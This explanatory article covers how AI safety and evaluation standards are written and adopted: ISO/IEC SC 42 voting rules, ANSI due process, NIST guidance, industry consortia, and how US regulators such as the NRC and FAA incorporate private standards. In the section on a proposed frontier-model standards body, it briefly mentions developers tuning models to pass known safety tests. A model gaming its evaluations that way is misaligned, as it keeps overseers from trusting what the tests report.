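# Who writes AI evaluation and safety standards, and how standards bodies relate to regulators

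## What does a standards body do, and how does it differ from an oversight body?

A standards body writes and revises standards, which are written specifications, meant for repeated use, of how to build, test or manage something. One example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental federation of national standards institutes. An oversight body is a commission, agency or department with public authority to supervise companies or the organisations that check them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for instance, supervises the country's financial markets. In artificial intelligence, the distinction has become unclear because governments and AI companies have proposed new bodies that would do some of the work of both.

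Under the formal definition given by the Croatian standards institute HZN, a standard must be established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus means general agreement after a set procedure for hearing objections, and does not require unanimity. People also use the word "standard" more loosely. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's computing platform, which became "the industry standard" for training advanced AI models because nearly everyone used it, without a committee vote.

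AI has many statements of principle, but these differ from standards, which have to be specific enough to check. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched a set of principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from the largest AI companies present. One line, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." Few people would object to that, but it is too general to test a model against.

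The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, separates requirements, which use "shall", from guidelines, which use "should" or "may" (*Role of Standards*, 2024). Consensus guidance usually means guidelines that a group has agreed on through a set procedure. Requirements and guidelines are both voluntary when a standards body issues them, and someone else has to make them compulsory.

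### Five jobs, and one test that needs all of them

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* a US standards body to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Hassabis had several dangers in mind, including that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. Five separate jobs lie between a concern like this and any consequence for a company.

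Somebody has to **write the standard**. For the biological test, this means deciding which tasks to set, whether the testers switch off the model's safeguards, whom to compare (novices using the model against novices using a search engine, say) and how experts will score the results. An ISO committee, a government institute, a university group or the AI company could do this. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Hassabis would have his proposed body revise its tests about every quarter at first, and eventually keep some of them secret from the companies, so that developers could not tune a model to pass.

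A measurement also needs a limit. Suppose a sound test shows that a model raises a novice's chance of completing some worrying step from 5% to 15%. Biological evidence cannot settle whether that is too much, because the answer depends on how much risk a society will accept in return for a useful model. NTIA found that standards organisations hesitate to make such decisions and may be poorly equipped to. They can publish ways of measuring a risk without saying how much of it is unacceptable, and NTIA concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements have to set that limit. This is probably the most natural place for a standards body's work to end and an oversight body's to begin, though several of the 2026 proposals go further.

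Next, somebody has to **adopt the standard as a requirement**. A legislature could write the biological test into a statute, or an agency could cite it in a regulation. A government department could refuse to buy any model that had not passed, or a company could promise to use the test. Hassabis wants companies to share models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The text of the test might not change when it became mandatory, but companies could no longer decline to take it.

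**Testing or auditing against the standard** is a third job. The developer can run the biological test itself, but it would then be judging its own product. Hassabis would have the new body work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government's own research centres. The government already tests some private products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute, has tested companies' facial recognition software since 2002 and found that accuracy differed by race and gender. Outside firms could also run the test, but they need access to the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist, notes that companies now grant such access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure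 agreements.

Auditors often examine the company instead of the model. They ask whether it ran the biological test when it was supposed to, who saw the result and whether anybody acted on it. The general term for such checking is "conformity assessment". NIST's *Conformity assessment* defines the term to include a supplier's own declaration, sampling, testing, inspection and certification by an outside party.

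If the tester is an outside firm, someone should **approve the auditors** by checking that they know the biology and have no stake in the result. Established industries have institutions for this. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies. A national accreditation body usually vouches for those certifiers, though ISO lets each one decide whether to seek accreditation. The United States has no central control over any of this, according to the Standards Portal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, and many laboratories and certifiers there may choose to go without accreditation.

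Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that California adopted in September 2026. From January 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register with a state agency (the governor has since brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year). Auditors may also apply for a higher, voluntary status as independent verification organisations. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for what is being audited. AI companies do not have to commission an audit to do business in the state, although an audit may help a company that faces a lawsuit.

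The last step is **punishing breaches**. Suppose a company skips the biological test, or fails it and releases the model anyway. A private certifier can withdraw the company's certificate and an industry association can expel it, but keeping the model off the market against the company's will takes public authority. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A weaker route already exists. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that break public safety promises. The commission's reach would depend on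 what the companies had chosen to promise.

A standards body writes standards, more or less by definition, while an oversight body needs the power to adopt requirements, to punish, or both. Testing and the approval of auditors can fall to either one or to another organization. An organization's name doesn't reliably show which of these jobs it does. The "Standards Body" that Hassabis described would write the tests, decide which models count as frontier models, help run the assessments and, if things became serious enough, coordinate a slowdown among developers. ISO, which is also called a standards body, does none of these things. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations would rather split such a body from the start, with separate funding and structures for writing specifications, maintaining shared testing equipment and carrying out evaluations, because they want to keep AI companies'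 money away from the definition of "safe".

### What the standard is about

The term "AI safety standards" can refer to two quite different kinds of document. A product standard sets requirements for the model itself. It might require that no publicly released model raise a novice's success on the biological test above some level. An evaluation-method standard specifies how to run the test so that two laboratories examining the same model get comparable results, but it doesn't set a limit.

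A management standard covers a company's procedures. The best-known in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls the cornerstone of the international set of standards. Organisations that adopt it must show that they can evaluate and reduce risks, document their data properly and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and independent auditors can check whether they do. Because the certificate covers only procedures, a company could hold one even if its newest model had alarming results on the biological test. NTIA warns that if a standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, neither governments nor users can assume that a compliant company has managed its risks acceptably.

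Standards bodies also write standards for auditors' conduct. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers firms that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers those that audit AI management systems. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without generally accepted standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did, how much assurance the findings carry, or what qualifications the auditor has.

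### Who writes AI standards and guidance

Most of the formal documents come from a handful of organisations:

- ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, jointly publish the 42001 family and most other general AI standards.
- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes technical standards through its own standards arm.
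- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works on AI standards alongside its older work on communications.
- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, are writing the standards that will support the high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act, at the European Commission's request.
- The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also writes standards for AI.
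- NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that organisations well beyond the US government use.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models and issues guidance on testing them.
- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium, writes specifications for recording where a piece of digital content came from.
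- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, issued AI principles in 2019 that its 38 members, the European Union and nine other countries have endorsed.

Standards bodies differ widely in who may take part. Some are consortia of companies, and others give seats to academics and civil society. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone can join the discussion on its mailing list. Mueller and Yoo find that the adoption of all these organisations' standards depends mainly on the market. ISO, for example, cannot compel anyone to adopt its standards.

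### Four ties between a standards body and an overseer

The writer of a standard usually lacks the power to impose it, so the standard's effect depends largely on how its writer and the overseer are connected. Most cases fit one of four arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides the final text.

| Tie | How it works | Last word on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The standards body publishes recommendations, and the overseer may use, change or ignore them | The standards body for its own document, the overseer for any rule it makes from it |
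| Reports to | The overseer approves the standards body's rules, budget or members | The overseer, if it approves the rules; otherwise the standards body's board |
| Sits inside | The people who write the standards work for the overseer | The head of the agency, within the limits of the law |
| Stands apart | No overseer has a formal say | The standards body's own board or members |

A standards body can advise a regulator, as NIST does when another agency adopts its framework. It can also report to one. The usual model for this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under the supervision of the SEC. If an FAA-style agency for AI wrote its own tests, the standards body would be part of the regulator. The clearest example of a standards body independent of regulators is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI,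 which is still only planned. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set it up without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported.

A standards body can have different kinds of ties to regulators at the same time. ISO operates separately from most of the world's regulators most of the time, but when an agency consults an ISO standard while drafting a rule, ISO is in effect an adviser, whether or not it intended to be. An overseer can also influence a private standard without controlling its text, because it may refuse to adopt the standard. A standards body that knows this will probably write with the overseer in mind.

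### Why the question became pressing in 2026

This was a specialists' subject for years, until June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models before release and the government forced the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Trump had cancelled a signing event for an earlier version of the order in May because, Fortune (2026) reported, that text might have got in the way of the US lead over China. According to TechCentral, the shutdown proved that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight, and the industry wanted a more orderly procedure.

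Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July. Within a day the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had praised it, while Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency to hold the authority. Days later, Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) that the administration was itself considering an independent, FINRA-like regulator to vet AI models. That version stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead with a body of their own. Its standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The work resembles what Hassabis proposed in July, and FINRA is still the model, but the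 new body would stand apart from the government instead of reporting to it.

The White House then took a different route. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord did not create a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to meet regularly to set standards among themselves. On 3 December they agreed to have an external auditor by the end of the month and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards are due. The companies write the standards, adopt them and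 choose who checks them. Only punishing breaches is left to government, and the accord contains no new legal duty to enforce.

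## How is consensus guidance on AI written and approved?

Most formal international standards on AI come from one committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and IEC share a technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. The members are countries, each represented by its national standards institute. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States and also runs the committee's secretariat. Participating members vote throughout the process, while observing members can follow the work, comment, and vote near the end.

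ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022). It had 31 participating members and six published standards in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), count 45 participating members and 25 observers. By June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed 43 published documents from the committee and 49 in progress.

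### From proposal to publication

All of these documents go through the procedures in the *ISO/IEC Directives*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations. Suppose the British Standards Institution (BSI) wanted an international standard for the biological test, in which novices attempt a worrying task with and without a model's help.

BSI would start with a **proposal** that gives its reasons, includes at least an outline of the text, and names a project leader. SC 42's participating members would then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair wanted a faster decision. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five countries must commit experts to the work. A country that votes no must give a reason or its vote doesn't count, but the secretariat isn't allowed to judge the merits of that reason.

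Next, a working group of experts nominated by the countries writes the **working draft**. The experts would make most of the decisions a tester cares about at this stage, such as which tasks to set, how many novices to recruit and whether to leave the model's safeguards on. The rules set no length for this stage, which ends when the group reaches consensus.

The **committee draft** then goes to all of SC 42's members for eight to 16 weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment. New drafts keep circulating until the chair finds that the participating members agree, or until the committee gives up. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

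The next stage is the **enquiry**, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies, including those of countries that never joined SC 42. A country can't vote yes on the condition that a clause is changed. If it can't accept the draft, it has to vote no and give technical reasons. A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication.

Otherwise the working group revises the text and the national bodies usually hold a six-week **final vote**, during which nobody can make technical changes. If the draft passes, ISO and IEC have six weeks to publish it. If it fails, the committee can rework it, cancel it, or publish it as a Technical Specification, a lesser document for subjects that are still developing.

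ISO and IEC cancel any project that hasn't reached the final vote within 36 months, though the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. The limit excludes time that laboratories spend comparing their results, which would help BSI because a test like this would need trials in several places.

Revision can begin at any time, and the committee must review a first edition within five years. It can then confirm, change or withdraw the standard. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years.

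### Consensus first, then a vote

Before the enquiry, the committee works mainly by consensus. ISO and IEC define this as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The chair and the committee's other officers decide which interests are important and whether opposition is sustained. Persistent objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but have no veto. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote can be enough.

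The committee sometimes goes ahead despite objections. At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed a ballot on a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of AI applications, and Australia and Brazil abstained. The committee asked for the ballot anyway (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). By June 2026, a project with almost the same title had reached the committee-draft stage.

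The enquiry and the final vote follow a fixed rule instead. A draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, are against.

Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments.

If 30 participating members vote on BSI's draft, with 21 in favour and 9 against, and nobody else votes, the draft fails. It meets the first condition because 70% of the votes are in favour, but 30% are against, which is more than a quarter.

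Small changes could reverse that result. If two of the nine opponents had sent no technical comments, their votes wouldn't count, and the draft would pass with 7 out of 28 against, exactly a quarter. It would also pass if six observers or outside countries voted yes, since 9 out of 36 is a quarter too.

When only participating members vote, a draft effectively needs 75% approval, so the two-thirds condition makes no difference. If all 45 of SC 42's participating members voted and nobody else did, 12 countries could block a standard.

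### How ISO/IEC 42001 got through

Work on the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 was under way by September 2022, when SC 42's business plan listed a Canadian, Marta Janczarski, as its editor. The enquiry draft was open for public comment in Britain around the end of that year. Comments would close "very early in the new year", according to a notice on the site of AI Standards Hub (2022), a British initiative that encourages wider participation in standards work.

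The final vote ran for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023). The current rules provide for six weeks. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December. About a year passed between the enquiry and publication, even though the committee had a complete draft at the start of that period.

Technical Specifications can move faster at the end because they need only one eight-week vote. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, SC 42's overview of AI testing, came out on 26 May 2025, and the finished document followed on 3 November (ISO/IEC, 2025, catalogue entry). It adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025, product page) and was one of the committee's first documents specifically about testing AI systems.

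### ANSI's due-process rules

ISO's voting rules are about countries and don't require any particular mix of companies, academics and consumer groups. ANSI's rules for American National Standards do address that mix. ANSI, a private organisation, accredits other bodies to develop these standards and sets the procedures they must follow. The current requirements date from ANSI (2025) and are unchanged in ANSI (2026).

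The first requirement is openness. Anyone with a direct and material interest in a standard may take part, and the developer can't make a vote depend on joining an organisation or set up undue financial barriers. It must also seek a balance of interests, considering at least three categories: producers, users and a "general interest" group for people whose interests no other category covers. By ANSI's traditional criteria, no category should have more than a third of the seats on a group writing a safety standard. For other standards, no category should have a majority. (Electricity standards in North America handle this differently, by weighting the votes of different parts of the industry.)

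Developers have to announce new projects and publish their drafts for comment. When somebody objects, the developer must try to resolve the objection and explain in writing what it did and why. If it can't resolve the objection, it has to show it to the voting members, who can then change their votes. Appeals go to the developer first and then to ANSI, and they mostly concern procedure. An objector can complain that nobody properly considered a technical argument, but usually can't ask the appeals panel to decide who was right.

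For AI, the balance rule is probably the most important of these. A group writing a safety evaluation under this rule could normally give AI developers no more than a third of its seats. But ANSI can approve a different formula for balance, and an unbalanced group may only have to show that it tried to recruit other people. Nobody has to check whether one interest dominates the process unless somebody complains in writing.

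ANSI also lets standards developers set their own numerical test for consensus. Its example requires a majority of the group to vote and at least two-thirds of those voting to approve. BSI's hypothetical 21–9 vote, which would fail at ISO, would pass under this test. These rules don't apply to SC 42's international votes, even though ANSI runs the committee's secretariat.

### NIST and the consortia

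NIST, the US measurement institute, usually produces guidance without a vote. Its staff write a draft, ask for public comments, often hold workshops, and then decide what to change. The AI Risk Management Framework took 18 months, from a public request for information in July 2021, through two drafts in 2022, to publication in January 2023.

NIST was quicker with the framework's companion on generative AI, which produces text or images. An executive order called for the document in October 2023, and NIST published it the following July. SC 42 has a similar project, a specification on addressing risks in generative AI. The proposal form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* (2024), is dated 29 October 2024, three months after NIST finished. In June 2026 the specification was still a committee draft.

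NIST saves time because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. People who comment on a draft have no vote, and NIST, unlike an ANSI developer, doesn't have to put their unresolved objections to a voting group. The agency can take the slower route when it wants formal consensus. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) sets out how its information technology laboratory can seek consensus under ANSI's rules by polling interested parties on a draft, a process called a canvass.

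NIST has also tried to combine the two approaches. In its "zero drafts" pilot, it gathers views from a wider range of people, writes a preliminary text and passes it to the formal standards committees. Some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that they were sceptical of such schemes because commenting on a draft gave them less influence than full participation in the committee.

Consortia can set their own membership and procedures. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) for the performance and safety of AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI companies founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on safety practices. Roberts and Ziosi describe these as "standards-like documents", which can serve much the same purpose as a formal standard. The consortia are faster and better informed because they work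 more closely with the companies building advanced models, but this also gives the companies being tested a larger part in designing the tests.

Consortium documents can also enter the formal system. A committee may adopt an outside organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification if a simple majority approves it in an eight-week ballot. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another kind of document or let it lapse. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts bring less scrutiny and a greater risk of corporate capture, in which the committee ends up serving the companies it is supposed to hold to a standard.

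MLCommons, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have formal liaisons with SC 42. Liaison organisations of their type can comment, propose new projects and supply experts, but they can't vote. ISO lists 26 of them, up from 13 in the 2022 business plan, and the Frontier Model Forum isn't on the list.

### Who takes part

Knowing what share of SC 42's experts work for AI companies would be useful, but the committee's public documents list members by country and include little information about employers. Roberts and Ziosi found the same problem across standards bodies, many of which don't reveal who proposed or drafted a standard. This was one reason they did interviews.

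The researchers interviewed 50 people who knew about AI standards, choosing them to cover as wide a range of positions as possible. Some wrote standards in the traditional bodies, some worked in competing consortia, and others used standards in government or business. The researchers wanted people from outside the traditional bodies because standards-writers have an interest in seeing more standards. One interviewee said that for some standards-writers, "everything looks like a nail". The interviews were semi-structured, with common topics but no fixed questionnaire, and focused on harmful bias in large language models.

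Several interviewees said that established technology companies had a lot of influence. These companies can afford full-time standards staff, and some place experts on several national committees at once. Each country has one vote in ISO, so a company that persuades five national committees can affect five votes. Other large AI developers barely took part. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent, and suggested that such companies had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it.

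Small companies, civil society groups and countries in the Global South lacked the time or money to take part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Richer countries sent larger delegations, while countries in the Global South often abstained.

Another interviewee said that Big Tech pays people well to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the 80-hour figure as a general statement about technology companies' staff, but its source is this one person's remark, which was probably meant as a vivid comparison. The remark is decent evidence that the imbalance is large, but it doesn't measure working hours.

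The 2022 business plan gives a partial picture of who does the drafting. It names 32 project editors, counting people once for each project. China and Japan each held five of these posts, and South Korea and the United Kingdom each held four. The United States held only one, though Americans chaired the committee, managed it and led its working group on data. No editor came from Africa, even though the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Uganda were participating members. About 150 people attended in-person meetings and more than 250 attended online ones, so remote meetings may have made it easier to take part.

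### Is consensus too slow for AI evaluation?

The usual figure for drafting time is 18 to 36 months. ITU's report gives this figure, but its footnote leads back to Roberts and Ziosi, so the two count as one source. Roberts and Ziosi write that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. Those round numbers look more like ISO's planned timetables than averages of how long AI standards have actually taken.

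Under the rulebook, a standard that goes through every stage needs 12 weeks for the proposal ballot, eight for comments on the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final vote. That is a minimum of 38 weeks, or almost nine months, not counting time to write the text or deal with comments. Skipping the committee draft and the final vote would reduce the minimum to 24 weeks, which is still about twice the time between the quarterly revisions that Hassabis wants.

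SC 42's record on generative AI fits this. In June 2026, its project on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, was at the first step of drafting. A project on judging the quality of systems that generate text was at the same point. The committee hadn't even finished adding generative AI to its basic terminology standard, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. (The European committees writing standards for the AI Act have had delays of their own.)

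Consensus causes only part of the delay. SC 42 opened the ballot on its generative AI risk project almost two years after ChatGPT's release, so much of the delay came before the formal stages began. Efforts to make the process fairer also cause some of the delay, so speeding it up might mean that fewer people can join. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that newcomers who couldn't attend regularly sometimes reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

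Supporters of formal standards can reply that much of the content in these standards doesn't go out of date so quickly. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures and doesn't prescribe any particular test, so it ages much more slowly than a benchmark would. The draft was already well advanced when ChatGPT was released in 2022, and SC 42 could still publish the standard a year later.

Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar position. They think the traditional bodies should write process and management standards for well-understood problems, while consortia and government AI institutes write the detailed specifications for testing new models. For example, MLCommons might supply a benchmark for an evaluation process that an ISO standard describes. Roberts and Ziosi studied only bias and don't claim that it represents every AI risk. Bias is unusually hard for an international committee to address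 because countries disagree about what counts as fair. One interviewee pointed out that using a common American rule of thumb for detecting hiring discrimination could be illegal in Britain. A test for biological risks would raise fewer disputes of that kind, though it would change at least as fast.

The division of labour seems right to me for the tests themselves, but it leaves process standards rather dependent on somebody else's work.

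A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 while using a biological test that no longer detects anything. ISO's rules partly address this problem. When a document needs frequent changes, the committee can ask for a maintenance agency to update it, or publish the standard as a database with its own procedures. SC 42 could standardise how to recruit novices, run a comparison group and report uncertainty, while leaving the list of tasks to a smaller group that meets more often.

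Hassabis wants some tests kept secret from the companies. That would be harder under ISO's process, because ISO sends the full draft to every national body at the enquiry stage, and some of those bodies invite the public to read it.

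## How do regulators adopt standards that others wrote?

A voluntary standard gains force once someone with power over a company starts to use it. Regulators are the obvious example, but government buyers, insurers and judges can do it too.

The most direct method is incorporation by reference, in which an agency cites a privately written standard in a regulation. The cited text then has the force of law, even though the agency hasn't reprinted it. If a US agency did this with BSI's imaginary standard for the biological test, a company that left out the comparison group would break a federal rule.

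A gentler method is to recognise a standard as one accepted means of compliance. The regulation states a result, and the agency announces that companies can show they have achieved it by following a particular standard. They may use another method if they can persuade the agency that it works. Many would rather not have that argument, so a recognised standard can become nearly compulsory in practice. (The European Union's version, the presumption of conformity, gives companies a firmer legal guarantee.)

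Governments can also write a standard into their purchasing terms. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that LEED, a green-building standard from a private non-profit, became a baseline requirement for government-owned buildings this way. One of the models that the research organisation RAND sketches for AI security is a programme that authorises developers for federal use. A developer could stay out and lose only its federal customers. Insurers have similar power, since they can charge more or refuse cover when a company ignores a standard.

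Courts consider standards after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, and an industry standard is evidence of what that requires, but it isn't conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. The industry had no general custom of supplying radios, but the court decided that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them. An AI company that followed a weak standard could lose in the same way. If a regulation has already incorporated the standard, many US states can treat breaking it as negligence in itself.

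A court also needs records, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to verify their claims or properly assign liability after an accident.

### The American rules

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write, in their regulations and purchasing instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply the law in Circular A-119, which OMB (2016) revised for the first time since 1998.

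An agency can reject a standard as "impractical" if it would be ineffective, inefficient or less useful than another one. If the agency then uses a government standard instead, it has to send its reasons to OMB through NIST. When a suitable private standard is likely to be ready in time, the agency should join the committee writing it, or at least follow the committee's work, rather than start a competing one. Agency staff may vote on these committees and sit on the boards of standards bodies without committing the agency to the result. ASTM International, a large American standards developer, had more than 1,400 people from federal agencies on its committees when the revised circular came out.

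The circular's test for a voluntary consensus standard resembles ANSI's due-process rules, including the requirement that no single interest dominate. A body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would probably fail that requirement, although they could design their Standards Authority for Frontier AI to meet it. Even if it failed, agencies may use its standards when no suitable consensus standard exists.

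The circular leaves decisions about acceptable risk with the agency, the same division that NTIA wanted for AI.

### Why a regulation names one edition

When a federal agency incorporates a standard, it incorporates one dated edition. The Office of the Federal Register, which must approve each incorporation, limits its approval to that edition, so a later revision has no legal force until the agency amends its regulation. Otherwise a private committee could change federal law by vote, without public notice or any decision by the agency.

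When a regulation adopts a specific edition of a standard, the law falls behind as the standard is revised. In December 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, still held applicants to a 1991 edition of the IEEE's criteria for reactor safety systems. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes moving to the 2018 edition, which was already seven years old.

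The 1991 edition has no clause on common-cause failure, in which a single fault, such as a software bug, disables several backup systems at once. The omission mattered less than it might have because the NRC had its own policy on these failures. A regulator with fewer specialists would have had to rely on the 1991 edition. The 2018 edition added a clause, but the NRC proposed to make only its first sentence binding, which requires designers to address such failures. It proposed to treat the rest as guidance because the commission had recently accepted methods that the clause doesn't list.

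OMB wants agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if safety or new technology demands it. They can keep the old edition if the new one would cost more than it is worth, but they should explain why. Adopting the new edition means amending the regulation, which takes more time. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a new rule passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years, according to presenters at the workshop that Narayanan and colleagues report. Such delays support Mueller and Yoo's argument that people should compare private standards with regulation as it exists, not with an ideal version of it.

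Standards bodies often own the copyright in standards that have become law, and a small company may have to pay hundreds of dollars for each one or travel to Washington to read a paper copy. Some bodies, including ASTM International, let the public read such standards online for free.

### How the NRC adopts the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which covers the design, construction and inspection of nuclear plant components. Its committees include manufacturers, insurers, inspectors, plant owners and NRC staff. ASME issues a new edition every two years, and the NRC has been turning parts of the code into binding requirements for decades.

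NRC staff take part in the drafting, but the agency's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) acknowledges that they may disagree with a provision that ASME has approved. When the disagreement is serious, the NRC incorporates the edition and attaches a condition to that provision. Some conditions set a higher safety requirement than ASME's, while others excuse plants from a provision that research or experience has shown to be stricter than necessary. Since 1999 the commission has required its staff to identify every part of a standard that they leave out and to justify the omission.

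This arrangement seems sensible. The NRC gets thousands of pages of engineering it didn't have to write, and its staff learn during the drafting where the weak points are. Losing a committee vote does the agency little harm because it makes the final decision outside the committee. The arrangement depends on the agency employing people who understand pressure vessels well enough to disagree with ASME.

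Adoption is also slow. The NRC adopted the 2021 edition in August 2024. In February 2026 it proposed adopting the 2023 edition, but ASME, which publishes every two years, had already issued the 2025 edition. The delay costs plants some money. The NRC estimated that the latest update would save the industry and the agency a combined $10 million or so, after discounting.

The NRC has a faster way to adopt small changes. Between editions, ASME publishes "code cases", which are alternative ways of meeting particular requirements. The NRC reviews each one and lists those it accepts, with or without conditions, in regulatory guides that it then incorporates into its rules. It also publishes a list of those it has not approved. For code cases that need no conditions and are unlikely to attract objections, the agency now issues a "direct final rule", which takes effect unless somebody submits a significant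 adverse comment. The NRC published one on 26 September 2025 (NRC 2025), and it took effect on 26 January 2026 (NRC 2026).

The NRC may soon loosen the system further. In July 2026 it proposed letting companies request alternatives to more of its codes-and-standards requirements without seeking an exemption (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). That would bring nuclear regulation a bit closer to the gentler method, in which the standard is one of several ways to comply.

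### How the FAA recognises DO-178C

The FAA already uses that method for aircraft software. Its regulations require manufacturers to show that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing is extremely improbable, which its guidance has long put at around one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test software for billions of hours before selling an aircraft, so manufacturers need another kind of evidence.

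RTCA, a private non-profit that writes aviation standards, publishes DO-178C, the standard that most developers of aircraft software use. A joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, finished it in 2011. FAA engineers took part, along with aircraft makers and their suppliers. The standard divides software into five levels according to what would happen if it failed. Developers have to meet 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, 26 for level D, whose failure would be a minor problem, and none for level E.

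The objectives concern how people write and check the software. For example, developers must be able to trace the code back to written requirements. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone other than the author must verify the work for 30 of the objectives. The objectives don't measure how often the software will fail. They rest on the assumption that careful work, in proportion to the danger, leaves few serious errors.

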